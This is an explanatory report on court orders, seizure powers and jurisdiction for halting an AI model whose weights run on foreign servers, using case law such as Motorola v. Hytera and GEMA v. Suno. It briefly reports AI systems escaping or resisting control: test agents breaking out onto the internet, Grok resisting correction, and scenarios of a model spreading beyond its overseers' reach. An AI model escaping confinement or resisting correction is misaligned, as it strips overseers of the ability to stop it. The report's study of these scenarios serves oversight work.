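# Legal remedies for recovering control of an AI model hosted across borders

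## What it takes to stop a model running in another country

Legal remedies for recovering control of an AI model are the court orders, police powers, government orders and treaty procedures that a state or company can use to stop a model from running or to get it back. They are hardest to use when the model runs abroad. Courts and police have little power outside their own country, but a model is a computer file, and anyone who has it can copy it to a machine on another continent. Those who want the model stopped may know exactly where it is but have no one they can send to switch it off.

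### Weights, inference and copies

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers set by training. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference, and for the strongest models it takes many specialised processors. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is whoever runs a given copy, lawfully or not. The host is the company whose servers run the copy or store the file, and the host state is the country where those servers are located. The requesting state is the country whose authorities or courts want the model stopped.

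Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for some time. Recovering one copy also achieves little if others exist.

A model also cannot act on the world by itself. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) gives the example of an email in *The Law of Stop*. A model asked to send one only outputs a request, and a separate program that holds the password to the email account sends it. Agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human involvement, work the same way. This makes them easier to stop, because the separate program is conventional software. Revoking its password, closing its account or cutting its connection will halt it whatever the model outputs. However, the model and the program ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms, which may be subject to different countries' laws.

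### Four situations

A model running abroad is easiest to stop when its own developer serves it from a foreign data centre. The developer is known to hold the weights and can end the service itself, so the location of the machines hardly matters as long as the developer obeys. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company itself shut off both for everyone.

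Once a model's weights are stolen, its developer can no longer switch off the thief's copy. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that preventing use becomes very challenging once weights reach malicious actors. They list one technical defence that would still work after a theft, building the model to run only on particular hardware, but they class it among ideas that lack even a working prototype. The thief still needs processors, and a large model needs more of them than most people own, so there is a fair chance that the thief is using a host that could close the account.

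An AI system may also run on rented foreign servers with no one effectively directing it or readily able to stop it, a situation called loss of control. With no thief to arrest or operator to sue, any action has to target the host or the machines. Barnett and colleagues would first locate the hardware, for instance by tracing the system's internet address, and they suggest strict identity checks by cloud companies to keep such a system from renting more. They consider shutdown relatively straightforward if the system runs in a few data centres, but they are unsure it is feasible at all if the system has spread across personal computers. For that case, the measures they offer for further research include turning off parts of the electrical grid.

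There is little evidence on how seriously to take this third possibility. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 for analysis, and found two in which a system resisted being stopped. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. The other was the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept raising one political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case involved a model that had escaped to rented servers. But the low count is a weak basis for a forecast, because the database holds only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or earlier, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents under test did break out onto the open internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

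If a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, a court can order it to take the file down, but people who already have the file will keep it even if the developer fully complies. Each of them is a separate operator, and most are acting lawfully. Law can still slow new downloads and punish particular uses, but it cannot recover existing copies. Barnett and colleagues regard limits on open release as essential to most plans for halting dangerous AI because, they argue, proliferation could make control impossible.

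### What "recovering control" can mean

Someone seeking to regain control of a model may want to stop inference, block certain users from the model, or block the model from certain tools. They may also want the weights returned or deleted, and assurance that no copy remains anywhere. They may want to preserve evidence, such as logs of what the system did and records of who rented the machines. A remedy that fully achieves one of these aims can fail to achieve the others or even make them harder to achieve.

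The most common response is for the host to suspend the customer's account. This stops inference on the host's machines, but the weights may well still be in its storage, and the customer may have another copy with another host. Deleting everything removes the host's copy of the weights, but may also destroy the only evidence of who the customer was and what the model did. Cutting the power is cruder still, and Perez notes that it can corrupt the logs that investigators would need. A police seizure of the disks preserves the evidence but does not stop a second copy running elsewhere.

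The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 and not enacted, does separate some of these aims. It lists stopping inference, terminating access, suspending an identified pattern of use and shutting a system down as distinct measures. It would also require the weights and telemetry (the system's records of its own operation) to be preserved after the stop, and Perez finds no other proposal with this requirement. Preservation makes sense when a known company shuts down its own model and investigators need to see what went wrong. It is more awkward with stolen weights, because every copy kept as evidence must also be guarded.

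Verification is the hardest aim, and perhaps an unattainable one, because it means showing that no copy remains on any storage device the thief could have reached. A court can make someone swear that they deleted the file, and an inspector can confirm that one disk is empty, but neither rules out a copy on a drive that nobody knows about. Existing AI law does little to require verification. The European Union's AI Act sets up a chain of notices between the companies that supply a high-risk system, the companies that use it and the authorities, but according to Perez, none of those duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

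### Six sites for a halt

Even for the narrowest aim, stopping a system that is running now, Perez identifies six sites at which to act. In the table, the "deployer" is the business that puts the system to use, and the "model provider" is the firm that supplies the model, usually its developer.

| Site | What a halt there does | Where it falls short | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
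| The model | Stops new output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the program off from a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | Shuts the program down | The program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running, with its calls to tools already issued | Model provider |
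| The compute hardware | Withholds the processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not what the chips then do | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Cuts the electricity | Logs may be lost, and effects elsewhere remain | Utility or data centre |

Perez does not present the list as complete and mentions another site, the channel through which a group of agents communicate. Halting the system at any of these sites does not undo what it has already done beyond its own machines. Its messages and payments have already gone out, and the records it altered stay that way until someone repairs them.

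The last column describes a lawful deployment. When a model is stolen, the thief both supplies it and uses it, replacing the parties who would normally carry out a halt at the first four sites, and has no intention of halting it. The remaining parties who could do so are the host, which runs the machines under both the model and the program, and beneath the host, the chip maker and the electricity company. Much the same parties remain when no one directs the system.

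Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies, and found none in force that covers the servers, compute hardware or power supply that a model depends on. None provides for a halt at several sites at once either, though actually stopping a model may well require that. Anyone who wants a host to act therefore has to rely on older, more general law, whose reach depends on where the host and its machines are.

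### Making rules, deciding cases and enforcing

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers. Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020), an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, defines them as the authority to lay down legal norms (prescriptive jurisdiction), to decide competing claims (adjudicative jurisdiction) and to ensure compliance with the law (enforcement jurisdiction). The 2018 edition of the *Restatement*, a standard guide to American foreign relations law, uses the same division, as Ryngaert notes. The division matters because a state can extend the first two powers abroad but, with few exceptions, cannot enforce its law there.

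The leading authority is a century-old case about a shipwreck. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. After the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish court convicted him and sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something he did aboard a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

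In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey on the casting vote of its president. The rule that matters here is that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty permits it. But the court also held that international law leaves states wide discretion to apply their laws, and to open their courts, to things that happen abroad. Turkey's conduct fits both rules. It tried Demons for an event outside its territory, but it could arrest him only because his ship had come into a Turkish port.

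Andrew Serdy (2026) defends the judgment but concedes that it meets "near-universal disapproval". States later reversed its result for collisions by treaty, beginning in 1952. Most of the criticism concerns the idea that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. But the judgment's bar on enforcement abroad still stands, and Kamminga calls it uncontroversial and a correct statement of the law today. A state's courts may not even sit in another country without that country's agreement.

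Kamminga is stricter than the 1927 court on the other two powers, and reads state practice as requiring a sufficient connection between the state and the foreign event. A state whose developer has lost its weights could point to several connections. The victim is one of its own companies, the theft may have substantial effects on its territory, and if the model is dangerous enough, the state could plead a threat to its essential interests. The state could use any of these grounds, but none is secure. States long disputed jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality, they disagree on what the effects principle covers, and the conditions for pleading essential interests are ill-defined. Several states may also have a good claim at the same time, since, as Serdy notes, jurisdiction is rarely exclusive.

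To stop a model running abroad, someone with power over the machines has to act. The lack of a law, or of a court willing to hear the case, is seldom the obstacle. A country can make it a crime to run stolen weights anywhere in the world, and its courts can find the thief liable in his absence, but neither step shuts down the machines. The host could do that, voluntarily or under pressure, or the host state's authorities could. If neither does, the requesting state would need a treaty or custom that lets it act on the host state's territory, or it would have to break the rule against acting there without one.

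### An example case

A hypothetical case helps to compare the legal tools. A developer in state A discovers that a copy of its weights is running on processors that someone rented under a false name. The hosting company that rented them out is incorporated in state B, and the machines are in state C.

State A is the requesting state and State C is the host state. State B may matter most, because the company that can close the account is legally based there. A's courts have a plausible claim to hear the case but no means of enforcing a judgment in C. B's authorities can put pressure on the company but cannot enter the building in C where the model is running. C's police can enter it, but nobody in C has made a complaint yet.

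The host could stop the model running on these machines and hand over whatever it knows about its customer, which may be little more than a false name and a means of payment. Neither the host nor any of the three states can tell the developer whether the thief has kept another copy.

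## Injunctions against the people and companies that control a model

The developer in the example case would probably start with a civil court, because a private company can apply to one without first persuading a prosecutor or a ministry to act. It would ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, backed by penalties for contempt. A judge can order the customer to stop running the model or the hosting company to close the account, but the court doesn't send anyone to the data centre to switch off the machines, so the order's effect depends on how strong the recipient's reasons are for obeying it.

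### What the developer can claim

An applicant for an injunction must identify a wrong done to itself. A research group that merely believes the model is dangerous has no obvious claim. The developer has several claims, some stronger than others.

Trade secret law is the firmest legal basis for an injunction. In the United States it protects information that has economic value because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, and the owner does not have to register it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists weight values among the information that can qualify, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) likewise places weights under trade secret law and the surrounding code under copyright. The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), lets a court forbid actual or threatened misappropriation, which includes acquiring a secret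 by improper means and using it afterwards.

This protection lasts only as long as the secret does. In 2004 a California appeals court threw out an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs (*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*), because copies had spread so widely that little secrecy was left. A thief who publishes stolen weights may therefore destroy the claim against everyone who downloads them later. Courts can be more willing to keep an injunction in privacy cases. Perez cites *PJS v. News Group Newspapers*, in which the UK Supreme Court kept one in force after publication abroad and online, because further publication would cause further distress. A company would struggle to argue that publishing model weights causes similar distress.

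Copyright is a much weaker basis for an injunction. Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States because they are functional and created by an automated process. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* reports that several European scholars reach a similar conclusion, and proposes using the EU's separate database right instead. Only companies and individuals based in the EU can hold that right, so an American developer could not use it. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

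A computer misuse claim fits the break-in better than the later use of the stolen model. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim of unauthorised access sue for an injunction if its losses are large enough, but a thief who runs the copied file on rented processors is no longer accessing the developer's computers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act creates crimes but no civil claim, so an English claimant would normally plead breach of confidence. The tort of trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's movable property, helps even less. Perez notes that in *Intel v. Hamidi* California's Supreme Court limited its application to electronic communications that damage a computer or impair its functioning, and copying a file need not have either effect.

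Contract claims depend on what the defendant agreed to. The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy argues, in an article summarised by Rutgers Law, that developers of closed models combine trade secret law with terms of use that forbid reverse engineering. These terms help against an employee or customer who breaks them, but not against an outside thief who never agreed to them. A developer that releases its weights openly may have only the licence to rely on. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes licences that restrict commercial use, volume or the training of competing models. As of late 2024, though, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms.

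### The emergency application

The developer must first show that the model running abroad is its own. Logs of the original download help, and so do shared mistakes. In *Motorola v. Hytera*, an American lawsuit over stolen software for two-way radios, part of the proof was that small coding errors in Motorola's program appeared in exactly the same places in Hytera's, according to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in Hytera's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025). A developer might similarly show that both models give the same odd answers to odd prompts. But a rival can train its own model on the outputs of the developer's model, and the two may then resemble each other even though nobody stole the weights.

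American federal courts decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction using the test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision. The applicant must show that it is likely to win at trial and that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, without the order. It must also show that the balance of hardship favors it and that the order is in the public interest.

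English courts require less on the merits. Under *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon*, a 1975 House of Lords decision, the applicant need only show that there is a serious question to be tried. The judge then asks whether money could later compensate the applicant if the court refuses the order, or the defendant if the court grants it wrongly. If that is doubtful, the judge considers the balance of convenience, meaning whether granting or refusing the order would do less harm.

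If the thief is unidentified, it is easier to show that damages would be inadequate, since nobody expects to collect them from someone known only by a false name. The American test also requires irreparable harm to the applicant itself, so danger to the public counts only under the last heading, the public interest. A company that describes its loss in commercial terms therefore risks a finding that money would be an adequate remedy. In December 2020, after Motorola had won at trial against Hytera, the judge refused a permanent injunction because a royalty on Hytera's continuing sales, later set at 100 per cent of the profits, would be adequate compensation. A developer would do better to stress that lost secrecy cannot be restored.

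If a warning would give the thief time to move the file, the developer can ask for an ex parte order, made after hearing only the applicant. Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires sworn facts showing immediate and irreparable injury, and a written explanation from the lawyer of why the other side should not get notice. A temporary restraining order lasts at most 14 days, but the court can extend it once for the same period for good cause, or for longer if the defendant consents. A longer restraint requires a preliminary injunction, which the court can grant only after the defendant has had notice. In England, the judge usually sets an early return date, a hearing at which the defendant can respond. The applicant must also disclose the points against its own case, and the judge may discharge the order if the applicant withheld any. Courts in both countries normally require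 the applicant to give security or promise to pay for losses if the order proves wrong.

Judges are reluctant to order irreversible steps such as deletion before a trial. A developer is more likely to obtain an order to stop inference and preserve the disks, because the customer can resume if the court changes its mind.

The developer must then tell the defendant about the order. Formal service abroad usually goes through the Hague Service Convention of 1965, under which an authority in the receiving country delivers the papers, which often takes months. But the convention does not apply where the defendant's address is unknown, and it lets judges order provisional measures in urgent cases without waiting. In such cases courts permit other channels, such as email. In 2022 the English High Court allowed a claimant in a cryptocurrency fraud case to serve unknown defendants by sending a digital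 token to their wallets. For a rented server, the obvious channel is whatever address the customer gave the host.

Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court. An American judge can impose a fine that grows daily until the defendant complies, or jail a person who is able to comply but refuses. An English court can imprison the defendant for up to two years, impose a fine or seize assets. The wording of the injunction has to be exact, because judges hesitate to punish someone for conduct that it did not mention. Perez reports that the US Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to decide, in *Epic v. Apple*, whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention what the company did. If an order prohibits running "the model", a defendant might argue that it does not cover a version that the thief has trained further, so a careful drafter would name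 derived models as well.

### Whom an order binds

English courts will also make orders against "persons unknown", people whom the applicant can describe but not name. Perez gives the example of *AMP v. Persons Unknown* (2011), in which the High Court restrained unidentified people from further distributing intimate images taken from a woman's missing phone. American plaintiffs similarly sue unidentified defendants as "John Does". The description must still pick out someone whom the court can notify. In *Cameron v. Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), the UK Supreme Court refused to let a claimant sue an untraceable hit-and-run driver because there was no way to bring the claim to the driver's attention. "The person who rented these machines under this account" would probably pass that test, since the account comes with contact details, even if its other details are false.

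If a model has escaped and no one is directing it, the only likely defendant is the host, and the developer would need a legal claim against a company that may have done nothing wrong. The DTSA covers some cases in which someone acquires a trade secret by accident or mistake and keeps using it after learning the truth, but it is uncertain whether renting out the processors counts as "use" of the weights.

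Orders can also bind people who are not parties to the case. In American federal courts, an injunction covers the defendant's officers, agents and employees, and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them, if they have actual notice of it. How this rule applies to internet companies is unsettled. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a website that left a customer's defamatory posts online was not in active concert with him. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a New York judge held that Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, had to obey an order against its customer, a music piracy site, because it kept serving the site after learning of the order. A host that keeps supplying processors to a stolen model looks more like Cloudflare, while a company that only stores an inactive copy is closer to the website in *Blockowicz*.

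Under English law, a third party who knows of an interim injunction and deliberately defeats its purpose interferes with the administration of justice. The courts held that the *Sunday Times* did this by publishing extracts from the memoir *Spycatcher* while other newspapers were under injunction. English judges are careful about third parties abroad, however. Their standard worldwide freezing order, which stops a defendant moving assets, affects a third party in another country only if a court there has declared the order enforceable, or if the third party is subject to the English court, has had written notice at a place of business in England and can prevent the forbidden act. By analogy, an injunction over a model would reach a foreign host with a London office but probably not a host with no office in England.

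### A defendant with nothing to lose

A court can fine or jail a defendant for contempt, but it can enforce those penalties only against money and people within its reach. If the defendant is abroad and has no money in the country, the daily fine grows but goes uncollected. Extradition is unlikely to help, because extradition treaties deal with crimes and ordinarily do not cover civil contempt. The defendant would have to avoid travelling or banking in the country, which may not be a hardship if they never did either.

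Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese radio manufacturer, in 2017, and the case lasted for years even though Hytera had a good deal to lose. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) that, by August 2023, Hytera had not paid into escrow about $49 million that it owed under the royalty order. Hytera had also sued in Shenzhen in June 2022, asking a Chinese court to declare that its newer radios did not use Motorola's secrets. On 25 March 2024 the American judge barred Hytera from pursuing that suit until she had decided whether it was in contempt over royalties on those radios (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2024).

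Hytera took part in the Shenzhen proceedings anyway. On 2 April the judge responded with an *Order for Contempt Sanctions* (2024), which fined Hytera $1 million a day and barred it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world, including products nobody had accused of using stolen code. The ban also covered resellers and anyone in active concert with Hytera who had notice. Hytera had three days to send the order to its customers and post it on its website in every language the site used.

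The sanctions worked quickly. *Weidan Fan Discusses the Anti-Suit Injunction in Motorola v. Hytera* (2024) recounts that Hytera appealed on 4 April and that the appeals court refused to suspend the sanctions on 6 April, calling Hytera's request to withdraw the Shenzhen suit too little and too late. The court suspended them on 16 April, pending the appeal, and Urgent Communications' *Hytera back in business, as appeals court halts sanctions* reported that sales could resume. Getting an order for payment took longer. In August 2025 the judge found the newer radios to be substantially the same product and, in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in unpaid royalties on them, plus interest.

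The sales ban put pressure on Hytera because the company depended on distributors and customers who would hear about it. The threat of a ban would not put the same pressure on someone who has rented processors under a false name to run a model for his own purposes. But it could work well against a hosting company, which has a brand, bank accounts and customers in many countries.

### Applying domestic law to a foreign theft

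Before enforcement becomes an issue, the court in state A must decide whether its own law covers conduct abroad. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only at home unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. In July 2024, the Seventh Circuit held in *Motorola v. Hytera* that Congress had done so for trade secrets. One section of the federal criminal chapter on trade secret theft applies the whole chapter to conduct abroad if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States, or if the offender is a US citizen or company. Congress added the DTSA's private claim to that chapter in 2016.

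Hytera argued that "offense" means a crime, because the Supreme Court had said in 2015 that this part of the US Code used the word that way. The appeals court answered that the Supreme Court had been describing the Code as it stood before the DTSA. It also set a low threshold for the act in the United States, which need not be a complete misappropriation or have caused the foreign sales. Hytera's promotion of its radios at American trade shows was enough to support an award based on its worldwide sales, with $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Motorola Ices Win as Justices Let Trade Secret Law's Reach Stand* (2025) reported. That left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Lower courts are still working out what counts as an act in furtherance of the offense, according to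 the National Law Review's *Extraterritorial Application of the DTSA* (2025).

Downloading stolen weights from a server in the United States would very probably qualify. Selling access to American customers might also qualify, because the court counted marketing and soliciting customers as "use" of a secret. A foreign thief who took the file from a data centre outside the United States and never dealt with Americans could still be beyond the law's reach.

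In the same judgment, the court reached the opposite result on copyright. Motorola kept its source code on a main server in Illinois and on synchronised copies elsewhere, including Malaysia, where the thieves worked. Its expert could not say which server they had used. Without proof of copying in the United States, Motorola could recover nothing under copyright law for foreign sales, and the court expected the $136.3 million copyright award to fall to perhaps a tenth of its size. An AI developer that serves its model from several continents has the same problem, because it keeps copies of the weights there. Even proof of a download from an American server may not be enough, since two other appeals courts have refused to treat a transfer from a US server to a computer abroad as the domestic infringement that the claim requires.

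Copyright laws by default restrict only conduct in their own countries, according to Rättzén's *Location Is All You Need* (2024). A German judgment of 31 July 2026 seems at first to be an exception. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and publishers, had sued Suno, an American company whose model generates music, over six songs in its training data. The Munich Regional Court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training even within the United States, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026). Suno could face a penalty of 250,000 euros for each breach, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026).

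The court could hear the claim about American training only because a German statute lets collecting societies bring all their claims against one infringer in one place. Other rightsholders, including an AI developer whose weights were stolen, cannot use that rule. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains that an EU regulation on choice of law required the judges to apply US law to copying in the United States, and that they researched the American doctrine of fair use themselves and rejected Suno's defence. The judgment is open to appeal, and JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* described it as not yet enforceable.

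Another part of the judgment may be more useful for stopping a model. The court found that the songs were reproducibly contained in versions of Suno's model on German servers, and it treated storing them there as infringement. If that ruling stands, a composer might be able to have a copy of a model removed from German servers when the model's developer, whose copyright in the weights is doubtful, could not. Developers would find it awkward to support such a case because, as Henderson and Lemley observe, they tend to argue in court that models rarely or never store training works. English law may differ. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court held that an image model which did not store its training pictures was not an infringing copy of them.

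### Orders that claim to apply worldwide

A court with power over a company can order it to act outside the country. The leading example began when Equustek, a small maker of networking equipment in British Columbia, sued a distributor, Datalink, for relabelling Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink left the province, ignored the court's orders and went on selling online from an unknown location. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink kept creating new ones.

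In 2014 a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide, and in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Google had done nothing unlawful, but the majority thought the order was justified because Datalink could not keep harming Equustek at that scale without Google's help. It thought an order limited to Canada would achieve little because most of the sales were abroad. It also doubted that any country would object to an order against selling pirated products.

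Google then asked a federal court in California for protection, and in November 2017 that court held the Canadian order unenforceable in the United States. It relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for other people's content. Equustek did not appear in court to argue the point. Google then used the ruling to ask the British Columbia court to lift the worldwide order. The judge refused in 2018, reasoning that American law did not forbid Google to remove the pages, even though it did not require their removal. Because Google had a business to protect in Canada, the order kept its force there.

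A cloud company could try the same defence against an American trade secret claim. Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property law, but by its own terms the DTSA does not count as intellectual property law for the purposes of other statutes. It is also an open question whether weights are the kind of content that section 230 protects.

European law allows worldwide orders but does not require them. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, had fined Google because, when people exercised their right to have search results delisted, it removed the results only from European versions of its site. In September 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Google v. CNIL* that EU law requires removal only across the member states, though national authorities may go further. Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*, a case about insults to an Austrian politician,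 the court held that EU rules on hosting companies do not prevent a national court from ordering a host to remove a post worldwide, within the limits of international law.

*Equustek* and *CNIL* concern different questions, although Perez treats them as divergent. The Canadian court decided what a judge may order, while the European court decided what one statute requires. All three disputes concerned lawful companies with offices and income in the court's jurisdiction. In *Equustek*, a worldwide order against Datalink itself had already failed.

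### Taking the order to another country

If the developer gets its order in A and asks a court in C to enforce it, the court will probably refuse. Courts enforce foreign judgments under treaties or local law, and most of those rules are designed for final judgments, often for money. Under English common law, for example, courts enforce only final foreign judgments for a fixed sum. Courts are cautious about interim orders because they may change within a fortnight, may rest on one side's evidence, and would require the enforcing court to supervise an instruction it did not write.

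The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 follows that pattern. It entered into force in 2023, first between the European Union and Ukraine, and the United Kingdom joined in 2025. It obliges its members to enforce each other's civil judgments, including some that order a person to act, but under its terms "an interim measure of protection is not a judgment". It also excludes intellectual property, and lawyers could argue over whether that exclusion covers trade secrets, so even a final order about model weights might not qualify.

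Interim orders are easier to enforce across borders within the European Union. Under the Brussels I Recast regulation, member states enforce each other's interim orders without any special approval procedure, provided the issuing court has jurisdiction over the main dispute. If the court made the order without summoning the defendant, the applicant must serve it on the defendant before enforcing it in another member state, which removes the element of surprise. The United Kingdom has been outside this system since the end of 2020.

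The practical course is to apply again, directly to a court in the host state, where the same evidence can be used even if the first order cannot be enforced. Nearly every large economy belongs to the World Trade Organization, whose agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, requires members to protect undisclosed business information and to let their courts grant provisional measures, including without notice where delay would cause irreparable harm. Within the EU, a court can grant interim relief even when another member state's court has the main case. England and Hong Kong have statutes that allow interim orders in support of foreign proceedings. Chinese law requires a court to rule within 48 hours on an urgent application for interim relief.

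Each application still needs local lawyers, translations, perhaps security, and a claim that works under local law. Delay can defeat an application. German courts often refuse interim relief to an applicant who has waited much more than a month after discovering the wrong, because they conclude that the matter was not urgent. A public filing in one country may also warn the thief about the next, so the developer has reason to prepare all its applications before making any of them. The host state's court may also favor the other side. Hytera, the defendant in the American case, sued in Shenzhen for a ruling that could have contradicted the American one.

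### How long a first order takes

Courts can grant emergency orders quickly. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential AI files, and it obtained a temporary restraining order within a week. However, that defendant had been identified and lived in the United States. In England, judges hear urgent applications outside court hours, by telephone if necessary.

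Getting a court order takes months rather than days once the other side takes part. Waymo, the driverless-car company, sued Uber in February 2017 over about 14,000 files that an engineer had downloaded, and got a preliminary injunction in May, about eleven weeks later. The analytics firm hiQ waited about ten weeks that summer for a preliminary injunction that stopped LinkedIn from blocking its data-collecting software. LinkedIn eventually won on the basis of its user agreement, more than five years after the dispute began. GEMA filed a non-emergency claim against Suno in January 2025 and had a first judgment 18 months later.

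These times run from the filing of a claim or application. They exclude the time the developer needs to notice the theft, trace the machines and assemble the evidence, which could easily be the longest part.

### The example case

In the example case, the developer's own courts in A could probably issue an order against the unknown customer within days. If the weights left a server in A, the claim would be strong, at least under a statute like the DTSA. The customer would very likely ignore the order. It would be more useful if the hosting company had an office or subsidiary in A, because the company, once notified there, would risk contempt if it kept the account running. The developer could also ask that court to make the company identify its customer.

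The best court is probably in B, the hosting company's home state, because it can fine the company and act against its directors, and the company's staff can close the account remotely. The company might reply that a subsidiary in C owns the machines, or that C's law forbids it to cut off a paying customer or reveal the customer's details. If either objection were sound, or if B's courts were slow, the developer would also need the application in C against whoever operates the building.

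With lawyers ready in both countries, getting an order that stops inference might take between a few days and a few weeks. The order would cover the accounts the developer knew about. If the customer opened another account with a company in a fourth country, orders from the courts of A, B or C would not bind that company, and the developer would have to find the account and apply again.

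## Seizure, deletion and remote takedown orders

An injunction stops a model only if someone obeys it. If the person running the model won't, a court may be able to send officers to seize the disks or let police shut the software down over the internet. Courts and regulators can also order a company to destroy a model, though the company must carry out the deletion itself. Legislators and judges developed these powers for cases involving departing employees, misused personal data and hijacked computers, so they only partly fit the case of a stolen model running abroad.

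### Taking the disks

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner of a trade secret can ask a US federal court for a seizure order without notice to the other side. If the judge agrees, US marshals seize the evidence unannounced. No state's Uniform Trade Secrets Act had offered this remedy, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *The DTSA's Ex Parte Seizure Remedy*.

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(2), a judge may order a seizure without notice to the target only in "extraordinary circumstances". The applicant must show that an ordinary restraining order would be inadequate because the other side would evade or ignore it, and that immediate and irreparable injury will follow without a seizure. It must also be likely to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the target used improper means to get it. The harm from refusing the order must outweigh the harm to the target's legitimate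 interests and substantially outweigh any harm to third parties. The target must have actual possession of the secret and of the property to be seized, and must be likely to destroy, move or hide that property if warned. The application must describe the property and, as far as is reasonable, say where it is. The applicant must not have publicized the requested seizure. The court takes custody of the seized property and holds a hearing within seven days.

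Few applicants obtain a seizure order. Five Minute Law's *Ex Parte Seizure Orders Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) counted only one or two in the first year, mainly because most judges who considered a seizure thought a restraining order would be enough. In an early exception, *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), a New York judge sent marshals to a former employee who had failed to appear in court to answer an earlier order.

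A court has good reason to expect evasion from someone who rents processors under a false name, but the application would probably still fail the condition about actual possession. The Senate committee that reported on the bill explained that this condition protects companies whose servers hold other people's data, because a thief who stores a secret on someone else's server does not actually possess the server or the data on it. Marshals could therefore take the thief's own laptop but not the host's disks, even in an American data centre.

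The English equivalent is the search order, long known as an Anton Piller order after a case decided in 1975. The applicant needs an extremely strong prima facie case, a risk of very serious damage, and clear evidence that the defendant has incriminating material and may well destroy it. An independent solicitor supervises the search. The order requires the defendant to let the search team in, and a defendant who refuses is in contempt, but the team cannot force entry, so the order has the same weakness as an injunction. The statute behind it covers only premises in England and Wales. In *TBD v. Simons* (2020), the Court of Appeal told judges to consider a milder alternative, the imaging order, under which an expert copies the defendant's devices and online accounts and nobody searches the copies until both sides have had a hearing. An imaging order may be more useful for a stolen model,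 because a defendant who hands over the password to a cloud account gives the expert access to files wherever the host keeps them.

European Union law divides the equivalent powers between two directives. The Enforcement Directive of 2004 covers intellectual property rights and requires that national courts be able to order a detailed description or physical seizure of infringing goods and related documents, without notice if necessary. The best-known version is France's *saisie-contrefaçon*, in which a court officer enters the premises to record or remove the evidence. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 provides for the seizure of "infringing goods" but has no matching procedure for seizing evidence, so the claimant must rely on national law. A developer whose claim rests on trade secrets therefore has weaker powers, unless it is an EU company that can invoke the database right.

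Even a flawless seizure does not recover the secret if the thief has a second copy, which is easy to hide. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. In a data centre, there may be no single disk to seize, because hosts commonly spread a customer's encrypted files across shared storage. Cutting the power can also erase the decryption keys and the traces of what was running, since both may exist only in the machine's working memory. Officers would do better to have the host's technicians copy the memory and files before shutting anything down.

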